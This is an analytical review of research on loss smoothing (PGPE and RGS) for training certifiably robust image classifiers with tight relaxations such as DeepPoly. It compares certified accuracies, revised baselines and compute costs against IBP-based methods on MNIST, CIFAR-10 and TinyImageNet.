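The verification results suggest that the starting point may still affect the trained network. After standard training with DeepPoly, MN-BaB settled almost every image. After PGPE training, it left 0.26% of images unsettled on MNIST at 0.1, 0.70% at 0.3, and 1.25% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Adversarial training typically produces networks that are robust but hard to verify. However, the smoothed loss could also produce them, and no images remained unsettled on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

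### Baselines that changed or disappeared

In the first version, the table for MNIST at 0.1 also included two IBP-based methods, SABR with 92.99% and STAPS with 93.53%. Both beat DeepPoly with PGPE, which reached 91.53%. The October 2024 revision leaves them out of the CNN3 table, though its text states that DeepPoly with PGPE does not reach the level of the best gradient-based methods. Leaving them out makes sense for a comparison of pure relaxations, because SABR and STAPS don't minimise a true upper bound. But someone who reads only the later table could think 91.53% is the best known result on this network.

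With standard gradients, DeepPoly certified 47.28% on MNIST at 0.3 in the first version and 66.69% in the revision. DeepPoly reached 74.28% with PGPE, which is a gain of 27 points over the old baseline but only 7.6 over the new one. The new baseline is fairer, and IBP still beats it by more than ten points, so the paradox remains. However, the 19-point change in the baseline is far larger than most of the effects in the table. Standard training with DeepPoly apparently depends heavily on details of the training recipe, so a large gap between DeepPoly and another method may partly reflect a poor recipe.

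### More samples for PGPE

PGPE usually evaluates the loss 256 times per step, which covers only 128 of CNN3's roughly 5,200 dimensions, or 2.5%. To see how much this limits training, Balauca and colleagues varied the number of evaluations when training with DeepPoly on MNIST.

| Loss evaluations per step | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | – | 94.02% | 97.14% |
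| 64 | 88 | 94.07% | 97.22% |
| 128 | 160 | 94.13% | 97.22% |
| 256 | 304 | 94.19% | 97.30% |
| 512 | 596 | 94.22% | 97.27% |
| 1,024 | 1,192 | 94.50% | 97.43% |

Certified accuracy rose with each increase in the number of samples, and the training loss fell much faster. With only 64 samples, training was unstable until Müller and coauthors lowered the learning rate. The direction of the effect fits the theory, since a better estimate of the smoothed gradient should help. But going from the fewest samples to the most raised certified accuracy by 0.43 points and took more than 13 times the computation. Well over half of that gain came from the final doubling, and there is only one run for each number of samples.

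The starting network matters more for judging PGPE itself. It already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%, and training with the usual 256 evaluations added only 0.17 percentage points, or 17 test images, in 304 GPU-hours. Even 1,024 evaluations added less than half a percentage point. I see no sign in these results that PGPE greatly improved on the starting weights.

It is unclear how far that carries over to the main comparison, where DeepPoly with 256 evaluations reached 91.53% on MNIST at 0.1, not 94.19%. The two experiments must have differed in some other setting. Starting at 94% also leaves little room for improvement. The compute required explains why nobody would test PGPE with enough samples to cover all directions, since even 1,024 evaluations cover only a tenth of them.

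### RGS on the same network

RGS averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed sets of weights. It gives a cleaner comparison than PGPE because, unless Balauca and colleagues state otherwise, its runs share their starting weights and training schedule with the standard ones. On MNIST at 0.1, CNN3 reached the following certified accuracies:

| Relaxation | Standard gradients | PGPE | RGS |
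|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With RGS, the three relaxations rank in order of tightness, which suggests that the reversal does not depend on starting from a PGD-trained network. IBP loses 0.77 points with RGS and 4.21 with PGPE, so most of its loss with PGPE probably comes from the optimiser or the starting weights. DeepPoly gains 1.84 points and ends up 0.65 points ahead of standard IBP, which is a smaller reversal than the one with PGPE but better evidence for the method.

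This result is weaker evidence for the discontinuity explanation. RGS cannot detect jumps, yet it helps DeepPoly at least as much as PGPE does here, so reduced sensitivity fits the result better. The comparison is not a direct test because the two methods started from different weights, and PGPE might have done better or worse than RGS from the same start.

### A smaller network and α-CROWN

Balauca and colleagues also trained CNN3-tiny, a version with about 1,100 parameters, on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1. It is small enough for PGPE to use α-CROWN, a relaxation that is tighter than DeepPoly but takes more computation.

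| Training method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| IBP, standard gradients | 82.46% |
| DeepPoly, standard gradients | 68.47% |
| DeepPoly, RGS | 82.66% |
| DeepPoly, PGPE | 85.00% |
| α-CROWN, PGPE | 85.15% |

Smoothing has its largest effect here. PGPE raises DeepPoly's certified accuracy by 16.5 points, putting it 2.5 points ahead of standard IBP. Its natural accuracy is also higher than IBP's, at 91.94% against 89.76%. RGS raises DeepPoly's certified accuracy by 14.2 points, which only brings it level with IBP.

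The baseline should again be treated with caution. With standard gradients, DeepPoly trails IBP by 14 points on this network but by 1.2 on CNN3 at the same perturbation size. A smaller network may have a harder loss surface, but after the 19-point correction on MNIST at 0.3, a poor training run is also possible. The 2.5-point lead over IBP does not depend on that baseline and is larger than any lead over standard IBP on CNN3, although the caveat about the PGD start applies here too.

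Any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound for an unstable ReLU. DeepPoly chooses the slope by comparing areas at that neuron alone, whereas α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to improve the network's final bound. In the earlier one-neuron network with w = 0.5, DeepPoly's lower bound is 0.5, although the true minimum is 1. With slope λ, the bound is 1 − 0.5λ, so α-CROWN lowers λ to 0 and gets the exact minimum. α-CROWN's bound is also exact for every other w between −1 and 1, which removes DeepPoly's jump at w = 0.

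In larger networks, the optimal slopes can still switch abruptly. During training, the single optimisation step sets each slope to 0 or 1 depending on the sign of a derivative. A small change in the weights usually does not change that sign, so the slope stays the same, but when the sign flips, the slope jumps. Backpropagation therefore cannot pass useful information through this choice. PGPE uses only the resulting loss values, so it accounts for the switches without differentiating them.

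Gradient training with optimised slopes is possible, however. Lee and colleagues used ordinary gradients to train their variant of CROWN-IBP, which also adjusts the slopes with one gradient step. The advantage of PGPE is that it can follow the whole loss, including how the weights affect the slopes.

On CNN3-tiny, α-CROWN's advantage over DeepPoly is 0.15 points, or 15 images, based on one run of each. α-CROWN used 5.86 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with 1.73 for DeepPoly. The experiment shows that PGPE can train with α-CROWN, but the gain is too small to show that the extra tightness helped. For the very small networks found in aircraft control and embedded medical devices, Balauca and colleagues propose even tighter bounds, from branch and bound or from constraints on several neurons at once. PGPE should suit such networks better than it suits CNN3, since its 128 directions already cover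 about 12% of the dimensions in CNN3-tiny.

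## Larger networks, stronger baselines and the cost

CNN3 is tiny by the field's standards, so Balauca and colleagues also trained CNN5, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Judging by its layer sizes, CNN5 has about 166,000 parameters on MNIST and 281,000 on CIFAR-10, roughly 30 to 40 times as many as CNN3.

### From a 13-point gain to a 1-point gain

In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, DeepPoly certified 84.34% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 with standard gradients and 96.98% with PGPE, a gain of 12.6 points. In the revisions, standard gradients reach 95.95%, so the same PGPE result is a gain of only 1.03 points. About nine-tenths of the original gain therefore came from a poorly trained baseline.

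Even the remaining point is hard to attribute to smoothing. PGPE's 128 random directions cover less than 0.1% of CNN5's dimensions. The PGD-trained starting weights may also explain much of the result, as on CNN3.

The revisions use RGS on CNN5 instead. The June 2024 revision took most of the RGS settings from PGPE and trained for 60 epochs on MNIST. The October revision used the same settings for RGS and standard gradient training, as on CNN3. Its comparison is therefore cleaner, although its RGS score on MNIST is slightly lower than June's. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the baselines from the June revision.

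| Training method | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 95.82 | 45.36 |
| SABR | 96.28 | 52.11 |
| STAPS | 96.05 | – |
| MTL-IBP | 96.25 | 53.81 |
| DeepPoly, standard gradients | 95.95 | 53.16 |
| DeepPoly, RGS (June) | 97.56 | 54.83 |
| DeepPoly, RGS (October) | 97.15 | 54.91 |

RGS comes first on both datasets in both revisions. In the June revision it also had the highest natural accuracy on this network, 99.34% on MNIST and 67.62% on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues tuned SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP for CNN5 and report the best run of each, so weak baselines are less of a concern here than in the first version.

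RGS's leads in October were still small, at 0.87 points over the best rival on MNIST and 1.10 on CIFAR-10. MN-BaB also left between 1.2% and 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 images undecided for both the June RGS network and MTL-IBP, so a stronger verifier could shift the comparison between them slightly in either direction.

### DeepPoly wins before any smoothing

DeepPoly with standard gradients, and so without smoothing, gives the more surprising result. On MNIST it leads IBP by only 13 images, effectively a tie. On CIFAR-10 it beats IBP by 7.8 points in certified accuracy and 10.5 points in natural accuracy (65.43% against 54.92%). The simple form of the paradox therefore does not appear in these two settings.

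This fits the crossover that Lee and colleagues found at small perturbations, though CNN3 did not show it. Depth may explain the difference. IBP's errors can grow exponentially with depth, as Balauca and colleagues point out, so tight bounds can help a deeper network more.

Smoothing then adds 1.20 points on MNIST and 1.75 on CIFAR-10. In their introduction, Balauca and colleagues write that the advantages of smoothing "improve with increasing network depth". Whether that is true depends on the comparison. The next table shows how many percentage points of certified accuracy DeepPoly with RGS gains over each alternative in the October results.

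| Network and setting | Over DeepPoly with standard gradients | Over IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny, MNIST 0.1 | 14.19 | 0.20 |
| CNN3, MNIST 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.65 |
| CNN5, MNIST 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 4.42 | 3.45 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1.75 | 9.55 |

The lead over IBP grows with the network, but the part due to smoothing shrinks. On CNN5 at 2/255, training with standard gradients already achieves more than four-fifths of the 9.55-point lead. The results on larger networks are mostly evidence that tight bounds help, and only modest evidence that tight bounds need smoothing.

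Percentage points may understate the MNIST gain, because so few images remain to be certified. RGS reduces the number of uncertified images by 18% on CNN3 and 30% on CNN5, so by this measure its benefit grows with the larger network. On CIFAR-10, the reduction shrinks from 7% on CNN3 to 4% on CNN5.

### The gap to CNN7

Most leading results in the field come from CNN7, which is deeper than CNN5 and has convolutional layers four times as wide. MTL-IBP on CNN7 certifies 63.24% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, over 8 points more than the best CNN5. To narrow the gap, Balauca and colleagues trained CNN5-L, which has the depth of CNN5 and the width of CNN7. With DeepPoly and RGS, CNN5-L reaches 59.34%, a gain of 4.4 points from width alone, but this is still 3.9 points below MTL-IBP on CNN7.

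Müller and his coauthors could not run DeepPoly on CNN7 because it needs too much compute and memory. IBP makes a single pass through the network, whereas DeepPoly has to trace linear functions back to the input for every ReLU. On CIFAR-10, CNN5 has about 6,000 ReLUs, CNN5-L about 23,000 and CNN7 about 230,000. Each trace in CNN7 also passes through more layers, and training must keep the intermediate results in memory to compute a gradient. RGS does not reduce these requirements, because every gradient it averages is a full DeepPoly gradient.

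It's therefore unknown whether DeepPoly with RGS would beat MTL-IBP on CNN7. Its lead on CNN5 suggests that it might, but CNN7 also uses batch normalisation and training techniques designed for IBP, which may not help DeepPoly as much.

The comparison looks better for someone who needs a small network. In the June revision, CNN5 with RGS reached 54.83% at 2/255, against 55.04% for CNN7 trained with plain IBP. CNN7 has about 17 million parameters, some 60 times as many as CNN5. CNN5-L, with about 1.3 million, beats that CNN7 result by 4.3 points. Smaller networks need less compute to run and are usually easier to verify, which matters for embedded devices.

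### Large perturbations

At large perturbations, RGS on its own loses to IBP. Balauca and colleagues report these results for CNN5, in per cent:

| Training method | MNIST 0.3, natural | MNIST 0.3, certified | CIFAR-10 8/255, natural | CIFAR-10 8/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 94.95 | 87.71 | 41.05 | 29.12 |
| SABR | 97.78 | 88.26 | 43.30 | 29.50 |
| MTL-IBP | 97.08 | 88.68 | 44.53 | 29.62 |
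| DeepPoly, RGS | 95.79 | 87.04 | 40.10 | 25.25 |
| DeepPoly, RGS, from IBP weights | 95.47 | 88.69 | 41.66 | 29.25 |

As on CNN3, they attribute this to a need for stronger regularisation than DeepPoly provides. A larger ε widens the range of every neuron's input, so more ReLUs become unstable. Each unstable ReLU may force a verifier to consider two cases, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. IBP training suppresses unstable neurons, perhaps more than robustness requires. Balauca and colleagues doubt that a simple penalty on weight size could replace this effect, because MTL-IBP already uses a well-tuned one.

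The CIFAR-10 figures support only part of this account. The RGS network is less robust than the IBP network and less accurate on clean images. Its adversarial accuracy is 25.93%, well below the 29.12% that IBP certifies and just 0.68 points above its own certified accuracy. MN-BaB therefore failed to certify few of the images on which the network withstood attacks, so difficulty in verification can explain at most 0.68 points of the 3.87-point deficit in certified accuracy.

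Poor optimisation seems a better explanation for most of the deficit, and the runs that start from IBP weights support this. Starting DeepPoly training from those weights raises certified accuracy at 8/255 from 25.25% to 29.25%, although the loss function is the same. Training from the usual start apparently fails to reach weights that also have a low, or at least acceptable, DeepPoly loss. Lee and colleagues described similar early settling.

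Balauca and colleagues use the IBP-started runs to argue that tight relaxations can still improve training at large perturbations. These runs improve certified accuracy over the initial IBP network by 0.98 points on MNIST and 0.13 points (13 images) on CIFAR-10, and they also improve natural accuracy. The MNIST result is one image ahead of MTL-IBP.

These runs also received a second round of training, which the IBP baseline did not. The table has no run that continued with IBP for the same number of epochs, which would show how much the extra training contributed, and none that continued with unsmoothed DeepPoly, which would isolate the effect of smoothing. It also has no row for DeepPoly with standard gradients from the usual starting point, so it does not show whether smoothing helps CNN5 at large perturbations.

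There may be little left for any method to gain at 8/255. In the benchmark results that Balauca and colleagues cite, MTL-IBP was only 0.13 points ahead of IBP on CNN7 with careful tuning.

### What a training run costs

The PGPE run on CNN5 in the first version took over 4,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000. For the revisions, Balauca and colleagues trained CNN5 with PGPE for one epoch and estimated the full training time from that. On MNIST, an epoch takes about 40 GPU-hours, so the full 150 epochs would take 6,000. On CIFAR-10, they estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch, or 7,200 in total.

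RGS needs about one GPU-hour per epoch on MNIST, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. That factor is plausible because PGPE evaluates the loss 256 times per step, while RGS computes two gradients, each requiring roughly as much compute as three evaluations. On CIFAR-10, RGS needs 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, making it about 22 times faster.

But PGPE is extremely compute-intensive, so anyone choosing a training method for CNN5 would compare RGS with MTL-IBP instead. The following table shows the GPU-hours each method needs for a full run. The IBP and MTL-IBP figures are the total training times that Balauca and colleagues report for a single L4 GPU. The RGS figures multiply the reported GPU time per epoch by the 70 epochs used on MNIST and the 160 used on the other two datasets. TinyImageNet, which the October revision added, consists of 64-by-64-pixel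 colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.17 | 0.67 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3.2 | 352 |
| TinyImageNet | 2.3 | 4.3 | 880 |

Training with RGS takes over 100 times as long as with MTL-IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet the factor is about 200, and it would be larger on the same hardware because RGS ran on A100 GPUs there, which are much faster than the L4 used for MTL-IBP. Training CNN5-L on CIFAR-10 takes 4.4 A100-hours per epoch, or 704 for a full run.

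DeepPoly accounts for most of this computation. RGS computes two gradients per step where standard training computes one, so unsmoothed DeepPoly should need roughly half as much computation as RGS and still far more than MTL-IBP. For someone who has already decided to train with DeepPoly, adding smoothing should only about double the computation. It is harder to decide whether to use DeepPoly at all, because the same computing budget could train a much larger network with an IBP-based method.

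The compute RGS needs also limits how much it can be tuned. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that *CTBench*, a benchmark that compares certified training methods under equal conditions, used up to 250 evaluations to tune each of its settings. At 352 GPU-hours per run, 250 runs of RGS on CNN5 would take 88,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 800 for MTL-IBP. RGS may therefore perform better with more tuning.

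### Later work

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBench*, report that recent algorithms lose much of their claimed advantage once the older baselines get a fair schedule, a fair verifier and well-tuned settings. All three had also worked on loss smoothing, where the results on CNN5 followed the same pattern when the DeepPoly baseline improved by 11.6 points. They also found that almost every algorithm could do better than its inventors had reported, so the IBP-based results against which RGS is compared can still improve with tuning. Mao and colleagues consider it crucial to reduce regularisation cleverly, particularly at large perturbations, which suggests that IBP's strong regularisation hurts performance there even if training cannot do without it.

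Balauca and colleagues make a more limited claim in the journal version of the smoothing paper than in the first preprint. They write in the journal abstract that they surpass leading methods "on the same network architecture for many settings". The CNN5 results at small perturbations support that wording.

Loss smoothing has had little follow-up. Researchers have largely accepted the explanation behind it but have continued to train with IBP. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes the success of loose relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity, and cites the smoothing paper as work on the difficulty of optimising tight ones. His own method, CC-Dist, does not address that difficulty. It first trains a teacher network adversarially. A student network of the same architecture then learns to reproduce the teacher's internal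 features while minimising a loss that combines adversarial outputs with IBP bounds.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, simplify the idea in AD-CERT. Instead of matching the teacher's internal features, the student learns to match its class probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the clean image, and a separate IBP term keeps the student verifiable. In a common setup, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over distilling features. PGPE also uses a PGD-trained network, but only as a starting point, whereas distillation uses one throughout training.

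AD-CERT has the best certified accuracies for ReLU networks as of June 2026: 98.53% on MNIST at 0.1, 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Its result at 2/255 is 5.7 points higher than that of CNN5-L with RGS. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks do better at 8/255. The architecture of these networks limits how much the output can change with the input, so they do not depend on a relaxation of ReLUs.

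Melis and colleagues also write that methods with tighter relaxations "consistently yield worse performance" than IBP training. That is too strong, since DeepPoly beat plain IBP by 7.8 points on CNN5 at 2/255 even without smoothing, but it does describe how the field has treated tight relaxations in practice. For example, the usual training recipe for CROWN-IBP starts with the tighter bounds and gradually switches to IBP as ε grows. The RGS runs that start from IBP go the other way, from loose bounds to tight ones, and at large perturbations they are the only smoothed runs on CNN5 that keep up with IBP.
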